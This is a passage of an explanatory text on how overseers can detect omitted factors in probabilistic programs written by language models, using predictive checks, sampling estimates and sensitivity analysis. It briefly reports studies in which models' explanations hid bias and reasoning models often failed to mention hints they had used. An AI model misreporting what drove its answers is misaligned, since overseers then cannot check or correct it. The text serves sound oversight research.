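To find an omission like the sheltered lane, the overseer needs ideas from outside the model. The overseer can give the description and the question to several people, or to other language models, and ask each to list factors that could change the answer. Any listed factor that has no variable in the program is a possible omission. The contributors should write their lists before they see the program, because the car experiment suggests that seeing it would narrow what they think of.

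Two lists can even give a rough idea of how many factors are on neither. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch some more and see how many are marked. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ factors, and $m$ factors are on both, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one list has eight factors, the other has ten, and five appear in both, the estimated total is 16. The two lists together contain 13, so about three are missing from both.

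This works only if the lists are independent and every factor is equally easy to think of. Suppose 20 factors matter. Ten are obvious, and each contributor thinks of each one with probability 0.8. The other ten are obscure, with a probability of only 0.1. On average, each list has nine factors and the two lists share 6.5, so the formula estimates a total of about 12.5. Together, the lists contain 11.5 different factors on average. The overseer would conclude that about one factor is missing, when the true average is 8.5.

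Evidence about causes of death suggests this worry is realistic. Slovic and colleagues report that diabetes killed about 39,000 Americans a year and homicide about 19,000, but the people in their studies judged homicide to be almost four times as common as diabetes. Two newspapers, sampled over a year, together reported 486 deaths from homicide and one from diabetes. Across 41 causes of death, people's judgements closely followed newspaper coverage, even after the researchers accounted for how common each cause was. The researchers note that coverage may also follow what people already think is important.

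Language models learn from text, including newspapers. Like people, they may fail to list a factor that matters a lot but rarely makes a good story. Two language models trained on much the same text are especially likely to miss the same things. Engineers call this common-mode failure. The nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, but their cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five.

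Choosing contributors with different experience is probably better than adding more of the same kind. For the canoe race, a coach, a physiotherapist and somebody who has rowed on that lake would be more useful than ten people who have only read the description. The rower is most likely to mention the lane.

Specific questions may help too. Slovic and colleagues collected examples of what experts tend to overlook when they assess risks: human error, how parts of a system affect each other, slow cumulative damage, people's reactions to safety measures, and single causes that disable several things at once. Someone making a list could reasonably go through these. For a race, slow cumulative damage could bring to mind a worn boat, and a single cause that affects several things, the wind. These categories come from studies of dams, aircraft and reactors, so they are only a starting point for everyday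 situations.

Someone then has to combine the lists, which takes more judgement than it seems to. One person writes "equipment", another writes "old oar", and a third writes "boat maintenance". Counting these as one factor or three changes the overlap between the lists and therefore the estimate. Russo and Kolzow found the same confusion about categories in fault trees.

The lists can also make a model look worse than it is. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Similarly, an overseer who reads 30 specific things that the program leaves out may lose confidence in it, even if none of them would change the answer much. A list only gives candidates, and we need tests that run the model to find out which ones matter.

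### Estimating what more samples would add

The language model itself is another source of factors. It can write many programs for the same situation, and some may include variables that the others lack. Eventually, most new programs only repeat earlier variables. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, published a rule that can be used to estimate the probability that the next variable will be new.

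Suppose a language model writes 20 programs about the canoe race with six variables each, which makes 120 mentions. Strength is in every program and effort in nearly all of them, but nine variables are in only one program each. If $n$ is the number of mentions and $f_1$ the number of variables mentioned exactly once, the estimated share of unseen variables among future mentions is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{9}{120} = 7.5\%$$

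For nine of the 120 mentions, the variable doesn't occur among the other 119. If the mentions had arrived in random order, the last one would therefore have had a 9/120 probability of introducing a new variable. The probability for the next mention is nearly the same.

The same estimate works for whole programs. Each of the nine variables would have been new if its program had come last, so one more program should add about 9/20, or 0.45, new variables. This figure is more natural for an overseer because it is the expected gain from generating another program. It also doesn't require the variables within a program to be independent of each other, which they rarely are.

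The estimate is rough. The count of nine could easily have been six or twelve by chance, which would give 5% or 10%. The estimate also depends on whether different names for the same variable are counted together. If four of the nine turn out to be other words for common variables, such as "fitness" for "strength", the count of single mentions falls to five and the estimate to about 4%.

The rule's serious limitation is that it only estimates what the same language model, with the same prompt and settings, would still produce, so it misses variables that the language model would never include. If 20 generated programs all contain the same six variables, no variable occurs only once and the estimate is zero, even if the programs omit half of the variables that matter. When a language model keeps writing similar programs, a low estimate is therefore weak evidence that they are complete.

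The 7.5% is a share of mentions, which can differ from the share of factors that matter. A variable that the language model writes into one program in 1,000 has a 98% chance of being absent from all 20 programs. Such a rare variable adds almost nothing to the estimate, but including it could change the answer completely.

An overseer can use the rule to decide when to stop sampling. Once new programs add almost no new variables, the overseer should change the generator by using another prompt, another language model or a person. The count then has to start again, because the old estimate doesn't apply to the new source.

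Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models for other purposes. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the rule to argue that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must invent certain kinds of facts at a rate related to how many such facts occur only once in its training data. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used how often each item appears in a language model's answers to estimate how much knowledge the model has that those answers have not yet shown. Neither paper concerns generated probabilistic models. Trying the rule on them would take little extra computation, at least for a system like Large Language Bayes, which already writes around 1,000 programs for one problem.

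### What influenced the language model

A generated program may not record everything that affected the answer. The inference algorithm uses only the code, but the language model read the whole description before writing the code, so details that have no variable may still have influenced what it wrote.

The same problem occurs when language models explain their answers in words. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) measured how faithful those explanations are, meaning how well the concepts they present as influential match the ones that really affect the answer. A second language model changed one concept in a question at a time, such as a detail about a person, while keeping the rest realistic. The researchers then estimated how much each change affected the answers and compared this with what the explanations implied. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid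 the influence of bias. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

Language models that reason at length before they answer have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer in multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, and neither study looked at generated programs, so it is unclear how often similar omissions occur in those programs.

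In a program, an unstated factor can get in through the numbers. In the small boat-race program, a win in the first race raises the probability that Alice is strong from 0.50 to 0.70. Now suppose the description mentions that Alice is 60, and the language model responds by writing 0.3 for her instead:

```
alice_strong = flip(0.3)
ben_strong   = flip(0.5)
```

After the same win, the probability that she is strong is only 0.50. Age has changed the answer, even though the program has no variable for it. Someone who reads the code can't tell whether the 0.3 reflects Alice's age, her sex, something else in the description or nothing in particular.

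Wong and colleagues gave all the athletes in their experiments gender-neutral names, so that neither people nor language models would infer anything about strength from a name. The programs printed in their paper also define strength once for all athletes, which makes it harder to give one person a separate number. Everyday descriptions often include names, ages and occupations, and programs based on them may well have separate numbers for each person.

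Such an influence is not always a mistake. If age affects strength, a lower number may be a sensible way to account for age without adding a variable. But the overseer can't check an assumption that isn't written down, and the program can't revise it. If somebody later explains that Alice rowed at the Olympics and still trains every day, nothing in the code connects this to the 0.3.

The language model can also count the same evidence twice, because in the Model Synthesis Architecture it sees the observations before it writes the prior. Suppose Kai has lost one race. With an even prior and the loss probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 from the earlier example, the probability that he is strong is 22%. If the language model has already lowered the prior to 0.3 because of the loss, the program applies the loss again and gives 11%, even though its variables and inference are correct. The language model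 could avoid this by writing the prior before it sees any results, but it would then know less about which variables it needs to explain them.

An overseer can look for these influences by applying the method of Matton and colleagues to programs. The overseer removes Alice's age from the description, or changes it to 25, and has the language model generate the program again. Because the numbers vary from run to run, this takes perhaps 20 programs from each version of the description. If the prior for Alice's strength changes and there is no variable for age, age had an unstated influence. If there is a variable for age and the prior for her strength still changes, the program may be counting age twice. If neither the variables nor the numbers change, the language model ignored the detail. An overseer could use this test to discover that the headwind never got into the notes.

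This comparison only works for details already in the description, because someone has to be able to change them. An overseer could add a sentence about a sheltered lane and see whether the next programs include a variable for it. That would show whether the language model can use the fact when it is given, but the overseer would have to think of the lane first.

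## Finding omissions by testing the model

An overseer can also run a generated model and compare its predictions with what happened. A program about boat races can simulate a whole season, and if the simulated seasons look nothing like the real one, something in the program is wrong. The Model Synthesis Architecture only checks that the program runs and returns an answer. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) warns that an ordinary error in a probabilistic program can produce a wrong posterior without crashing the program, and that the posterior's mean and histogram can still look plausible.

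### How a predictive check works

Statisticians call such a comparison a predictive check. The statistician George Box gave the reason for having one. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, described science as an alternation between estimation and criticism, and split a model into a part for each. If $M$ is the model, $\theta$ its unknowns and $y$ the data, then

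$$p(y, \theta \mid M) = p(\theta \mid y, M)\; p(y \mid M)$$

The first factor on the right is the posterior, which we use for estimation. The second is the probability the model gives the data, which we use for criticism. We can't use the posterior for criticism too, because it always adds up to one, however badly every value of $\theta$ fits. In *Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982), Box wrote that Bayes' rule completely solves estimation but can't deal with the most essential part of criticism. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) turned this into a rule that the posterior should be used only after a predictive check has failed to discredit the model.

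The most common version today fits the model to the data first. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, developed it in detail. In outline, it works like this:

1. Choose a test statistic $T$, a number that summarises some aspect of the data, such as how many races Kai lost.
2. Fit the model to the real data $y$ and draw values for the unknowns from the posterior.
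3. Use those values to simulate a new dataset $y^{\text{rep}}$ of the same size, and compute $T$ for it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, with new draws from the same posterior.
5. See where the real value $T(y)$ falls among the simulated ones.

The share of simulated values at least as large as the real one is the posterior predictive p-value:

$$p = P\bigl(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y, M\bigr)$$

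A value very close to 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect.

In one example, Gelman and colleagues measured how far 22,464 gamma-ray counts from a brain scan were from a model's predictions. The discrepancy was about 30,000, and anything above about 23,000 would have been enough to reject the model. They then listed what might have gone wrong: incorrect constants, counts that were not independent or varied too much, or the division of a continuous image into pixels. They could not tell from the check which of these was the cause. Likewise, if a program fails a check because it omits something, someone still has to work out what is missing, such as the injury or the old oar.

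### Checking the model of Kai

The obvious statistic for testing the model of Kai without an injury variable is the number of races he has lost. The table gives the probability that he loses every race, for different numbers of races. The second column uses this model before fitting, with strong and weak equally likely. The third column uses the same model after fitting to the losses. The last column uses the model with injury, before fitting.

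| Losses in a row | Without injury, before fitting | Without injury, after fitting | With injury, before fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |

A predictive check doesn't flag three losses, because a probability of 0.18 is ordinary. But after those losses, the model without injury already gives a probability of 2.3% that Kai is strong, compared with 17.3% in the model with injury. The omission therefore distorts the answer before there is enough evidence for a predictive check to detect it.

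Whether Kai's ten losses are a reason to doubt the model depends on why we are looking at him. They seem suspicious because their probability is only 0.014. But if we are looking at him only because he is the worst of 50 athletes in a league, his record is no reason to doubt the model, which gives a 51% chance that at least one of the 50 will lose all ten races.

The documentation for Stan, one of the main probabilistic languages, treats checks before and after fitting as the same method, except that the later check first conditions on the data. For Kai, fitting makes the check weaker. After ten losses, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to his being weak, and a weak athlete loses ten races with probability 0.028, twice the earlier figure. Some Bayesians object to posterior checks for this reason, saying that they use the data twice. In *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), Gelman replies that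 a low-power check only means that the model fits this aspect of the data almost automatically. That is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the choice of statistic very important for an overseer.

Suppose Kai wins his first five races and loses the next five because he was injured halfway through the season. The fitted model produces at least five losses in ten races 76% of the time. But Kai also lost five more races in the second half than in the first, and the fitted model produces that difference only about once in 2,900 simulated seasons. Unlike the total, the difference exposes the model's assumption that Kai's strength never changes. But to choose that statistic, someone has to suspect that his strength might have changed.

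### Language models as critics

A language model can suggest what a probabilistic model may have left out. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) describes a system in which GPT-4 with vision proposes several probabilistic programs for a dataset and a standard algorithm fits them. In a second call, a language model receives the best programs, their scores, the mean and variance of their predictions, and the data. It then writes a criticism in plain language, which guides the next round of proposals.

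The researchers tested this on four real datasets and two altered versions of each, comparing the results with programs that human experts had written. The system matched the experts in 9 of the 12 cases. It did badly on counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura, where it scored −173 against the expert's −142 (higher is better). Given the description of the data, GPT-4 drew on background knowledge and chose a standard model of population growth. That model was reasonable for falcons but couldn't represent the decline at the start of the period, and the system kept it despite repeated criticism. On a simulated version of the same data, the system scored −179 with the description and −136 without it, when it simply fitted a curve.

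The critic in this system received only means and variances, which the researchers had chosen in advance. In their follow-up system, *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024), the language model chooses the statistics. GPT-4 Turbo receives a program and a description of the dataset, including its column names but not the data themselves, and writes test statistics as short Python functions. The system computes each statistic on the real data and on simulated data, then multiplies the resulting p-value by the number of statistics tried. This Bonferroni correction accounts for the greater chance of finding an odd-looking statistic when many are tried.

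The first experiment with CriticAL is close to a test for omissions. The researchers generated data in which the level of radon, a radioactive gas, depended on uranium in the ground and on whether someone had measured it in the basement or on the first floor. They gave CriticAL a program that included uranium but left out the floor, and added two irrelevant columns to the data, for the county and the soil. Of 20 criticisms, five were statistically significant. Four correctly identified the missing floor variable, and the fifth was that the predictions had the wrong range. A language model that criticised the program without statistical tests tended to recommend adding every column.

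However, the floor was already a column in the dataset. CriticAL had to detect that the program didn't use it, which is much easier than coming up with the variable. If nobody had recorded the floor, the readings might still have formed two clusters that the program couldn't reproduce. A check could detect the clusters, and a language model could perhaps suggest basements as the reason, but this experiment doesn't test that.

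CriticAL also performed well on real data. On models from a public collection, the revised program beat the expert's original by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases. Part of this gain came from having a language model read the program. CriticAL beat a critic that was given only the code by that margin in 53% of cases and lost in 29%.

The correction for multiple statistics makes it hard to criticise a model using a short record. With the 24 statistics that CriticAL used in most of its experiments and a threshold of 0.01, Kai would have to lose 22 races in a row before the number of losses became significant. But the change between the two halves of his season would be significant after only ten races, since 0.00035 × 24 is about 0.008. CriticAL often proposes statistics like this one, which compare one part of the data with another.

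Later systems, including *VESTA* (2026), still use a similar loop of proposal and criticism. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how many faults such checks catch. The researchers planted 14 types of fault in probabilistic programs and created 200 test cases, all of which ran without errors. Checking whether the program ran and returned sensible-looking numbers caught none of the faults. A combination of predictive checks and other diagnostics caught 62%. When the researchers also compared each program's predictions for new data with those of a correct program, they caught 88%. With or without this comparison, the diagnostics raised false alarms on 2% of correct programs.

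The faults included dropped variables, and the 88% version caught nearly all of these. But Xu and colleagues report that the comparison with the correct program revealed them, and that program contains the missing variable. An overseer who had the correct program would not need to look for omissions. The researchers also tried an intermediate version, which compared each program with the best of a small library of standard models and caught 78% of the faults. This version doesn't need a correct program, but the standard models can still use only recorded variables.

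The same researchers also had nine language models write programs from neutral descriptions. Between 15% and 47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong, mostly because they assumed the wrong kind of random variation. Seven of the more capable models then tried to repair 98 of these programs. They succeeded in 84% of cases when they received the diagnostics, 71% after a review by another language model, 46% with no feedback and 36% when told that the program had passed its basic tests. The last result suggests a problem for systems that accept any program that runs, because telling a language model only that its program ran may make it less likely to correct the program than giving it no feedback.

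### Factors that never varied

No predictive check can detect that a model omits a factor if that factor stayed the same throughout the data. Suppose every race so far took place in calm weather. If one program has a variable for wind and another doesn't, but both give the same probability to every recorded result, no statistic computed from those results can show which is better. Their predictions for a stormy day may be completely different.

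Kai's case is more troublesome, because a constant factor can be mistaken for something else. Take the model in which he has a 10% chance of a lasting injury, and compare it with one that has no injuries but three levels of strength:

| | Model with injury | Model with three strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Loses with probability 0.2 | Strong and healthy, 45% | Strong, 45% |
| Loses with probability 0.7 | Weak and healthy, 45% | Weak, 45% |
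| Loses with probability 0.9 | Injured, 10% | Very weak, 10% |
| Probability of ten losses | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Strong, after ten losses | 37% | 0.0001% |
| Loses a race next season | 52% | 85% |

The two models give identical probabilities to every possible record this season, but they imply different decisions about whether to recruit him for next season, when the injury will have healed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no check based on predictions can distinguish two programs with the same predictions but different causes.

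Only new data in which the factor changes can separate them. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that chooses experiments to improve its models, and a coach could similarly have Kai race again after a month's rest. In many everyday situations, nobody can run such an experiment before the answer is due. We also learn nothing about injuries from an experiment that varies the weather, so whoever designs the experiment still needs some idea of what might be missing.

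### A missing rule in a game

A factor can also vary so rarely that the test misses it. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much harm this does in games. A language model writes a game's rules as code, and a search algorithm uses the code to plan moves. The code contains no probabilities, so the study is only an analogy for generated models of everyday situations. But the true rules are known, so the effect of removing one can be measured.

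The main game is a variant of chess on a 5 × 5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the other's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about half of games between competent players, but only 2.5% of games between players who choose moves at random.

The standard test runs the code on random games and accepts it if it predicts every move's outcome correctly. Code without the extra rule can pass with 100% accuracy. To measure the effect of the omission precisely, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written version that lacked only this rule. A player using that version won 40.4% of its games against a player with the complete rules, while two players with the complete rules were almost even (49.5%). The incomplete code was correct for more than 98% of the positions its planner visited, but the positions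 it got wrong included the ones that decided games.

Programs written by a language model did even worse. GPT-5.4-mini made 20 attempts from a description that left out the rule, and nine of the programs passed the test. Those nine won 34.5% of their games, compared with 49.9% for a player with the complete rules. Other errors in the code probably explain the larger deficit. The rule had not decided any game in the test samples for the nine programs that passed. In ten other attempts, the rule had decided at least one game in the sample, and none of those programs passed.

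If a random game triggers the rule with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ independent games all miss it is $(1-r)^N$. Multiplying by the cost of not having the rule gives the expected harm:

$$\text{harm} = \text{cost} \times (1 - r)^N$$

With $r = 0.025$, the test misses the rule with probability 0.36 after 40 games and 0.006 after 200. The harm in the hand-written case was 9.1 percentage points, so the expected harm is about 3.3 points after 40 games and 0.06 after 200. A rule is dangerous only if it is rare in the test and important in use. Aguilar Martín looked for such rules in Connect Four and found none, because every rule that made a large difference also decided at least 12% of random games.

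The formula assumes that a program will contain the rule if the test includes it, but in practice the language models failed to add it. In one experiment, two models wrote code from 40, 120 or 200 sample games and revised it after receiving messages about their errors on fresh games. All 120 programs lacked the rule. Aguilar Martín then discovered that the error messages had been cut short and rarely showed the relevant results. With complete messages, which gave the correct winner beside the program's answer, all 12 new programs still lacked the rule, although in nine of them the language model had fixed almost everything else. When the description included the rule, the model wrote it correctly on the first attempt.

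Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules they are given but don't infer rules from examples. The evidence comes from only one author, one family of language models and mostly one invented rule. A tiebreak after 100 moves is also arbitrary, so general knowledge gives no reason to expect it. But a language model shown ten straight losses might well suggest an injury, because injuries are a common reason for losing.

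By the same formula, if a stomach virus affects one race in 50, there is a 67% chance that none of 20 past races involved a virus. The true figure can be higher because real records are rarely independent. A virus tends to affect several races in one week and none for months. The study also suggests testing the program in the situations where people will use it. In another game, a faulty program made no errors in 2,000 random play-throughs but lost every real match. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. For everyday questions, this suggests testing a program on cases as unusual as the one at hand, since people often ask for an explanation because something odd has happened.

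### Adding a remark

Some tests need no record of outcomes. In the third Model Olympics experiment, Wong and colleagues used added remarks to compare their system with people, but an overseer could also use them to look for omissions. The overseer takes a factor from one of the lists other people made, adds it to the description as a fact, has the language model write the program again, and compares the two programs' answers.

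A large change means that the original answer depended on an assumption about that factor. To find out which assumption, the overseer can also add the opposite remark. If $F$ is the factor, $A$ the answer and $y$ the observations, a consistent reasoner's original answer is a weighted average of the two new ones:

$$P(A \mid y) = P(A \mid F, y)\,P(F \mid y) + P(A \mid \text{not } F, y)\,P(\text{not } F \mid y)$$

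After three losses, the probability that Kai is strong should be 50% if we learn that he was injured throughout, and 2.3% if we learn that he was healthy. Without either remark it should be 17.3%, because by then there is a 32% chance that he is injured. If the program gives 2.3% both with no remark and with "Kai was healthy all season", it is assigning zero probability to injury, even though no such zero is visible in the code.

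An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The factor may not matter, or the language model may have written a variable for it that nothing else depends on. The overseer has to read the new program to find out which.

A changed answer can be misleading too. People usually mention facts because they matter, so a language model may give a remark too much weight. A remark about the colour of Kai's shirt would be a useful control, since it would measure how much the answer moves when nothing relevant has changed. The test also takes a lot of computation. With 30 factors, both versions of each remark and 20 programs per version, the overseer needs 1,200 programs, roughly as many as Large Language Bayes writes for one problem.

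How much a factor matters to the original answer depends on the size of the change weighted by the factor's probability, given the results so far. A remark that Kai took a bribe would change the answer enormously, but very few rowers take bribes, so the size of the change alone is not enough to rank the factors.

### How strong an unnamed cause would have to be

Unlike a remark, sensitivity analysis doesn't have to name a factor. It estimates how strong an unnamed cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Gelman and colleagues list sensitivity analysis as a separate way of checking a model, alongside comparing the model with data and considering whether its conclusions make sense.

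The best-known measure of this kind is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017 for medical studies that observe people without assigning them to treatments. Suppose rowers who take an energy drink win 40% of their races and other rowers win 20%, so the risk ratio, $RR$, is 2. The drink may work, or the rowers who take it may have better coaches.

Let $a$ be how many times as common good coaching is among the rowers who take the drink, and $b$ how many times as likely a well-coached rower is to win. Coaching alone can then produce a risk ratio of at most

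$$\frac{a\,b}{a + b - 1}$$

The E-value is the answer when both numbers are equal. Setting $a = b = E$ and the expression equal to $RR$ gives $E^2 - 2\,RR\,E + RR = 0$, and therefore

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

For $RR = 2$, this is $2 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 3.41. Good coaching could explain the whole difference if it were 3.41 times as common among the rowers who take the drink and made winning 3.41 times as likely. If one number is smaller, the other has to be larger. For example, if good coaching made winning only 2.25 times as likely, it would have to be at least ten times as common among the rowers who take the drink.

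John Ioannidis and two colleagues criticised the E-value in 2019. One objection is that it only transforms the risk ratio, so every study with a ratio of 2 gets 3.41, whether the researchers measured 20 other possible causes or none. The E-value also doesn't measure how likely a cause of that strength is to exist, which depends on the subject. A ratio of 3.41 might be implausible for the colour of a boat but ordinary for coaching.

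The E-value also describes the worst case. At 3.41, coaching could explain the whole difference only if every rower who takes the drink had a good coach, compared with 29% of the others. If the figures were 34% and 10%, good coaching would still be about 3.4 times as common among rowers who take the drink, but it would produce a risk ratio of only 1.47. However, several weaker causes can together explain as much as one strong cause, so a high E-value doesn't guarantee that nothing is missing.

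The E-value is also harder to use with a generated model because everyday questions seldom come with a measured risk ratio. One could compute a ratio from the program, but if the language model guessed the program's numbers, the E-value would only measure how strong a cause must be to explain away a guessed association.

With a program, however, the overseer can check more directly, by adding an unnamed cause, like the variable `something_wrong`, and varying how common it is until the decision changes. Suppose you would recruit Kai if the probability that he is strong were at least 25%. As before, the unnamed cause lasts through all his races and makes him lose with probability 0.9. The last column shows how common it would have to be among athletes in general to change your decision.

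| Losses in a row | Strong, without the unnamed cause | How common the cause must be to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 0.000000001% | 0.3% |

As the losses accumulate, the original model becomes more certain, so an overseer who saw only the posterior would trust the last row most. But the model's conclusion also becomes easier to overturn. After 20 losses, it assigns almost no probability to Kai being strong, yet a problem that affects three athletes in 1,000 would be enough to change the decision.

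The overseer can also vary how severe the trouble is. If the trouble affects one athlete in ten and Kai has lost ten races, it has to make him lose at least 81% of the time for the probability to reach 25%. After three losses, even trouble that made him lose every race would raise the probability only to 21%.

These figures depend on the trouble lasting from race to race. If it occurred independently in each race, it would have to affect 82% of races, rather than 3.9% of athletes, to raise the probability to 25% after ten losses. An overseer who tried only independent accidents would wrongly conclude that the answer was safe. Several kinds of unnamed cause are therefore worth trying: one that stays with an athlete, one that affects everybody on the same day, and one that affects a particular lane.
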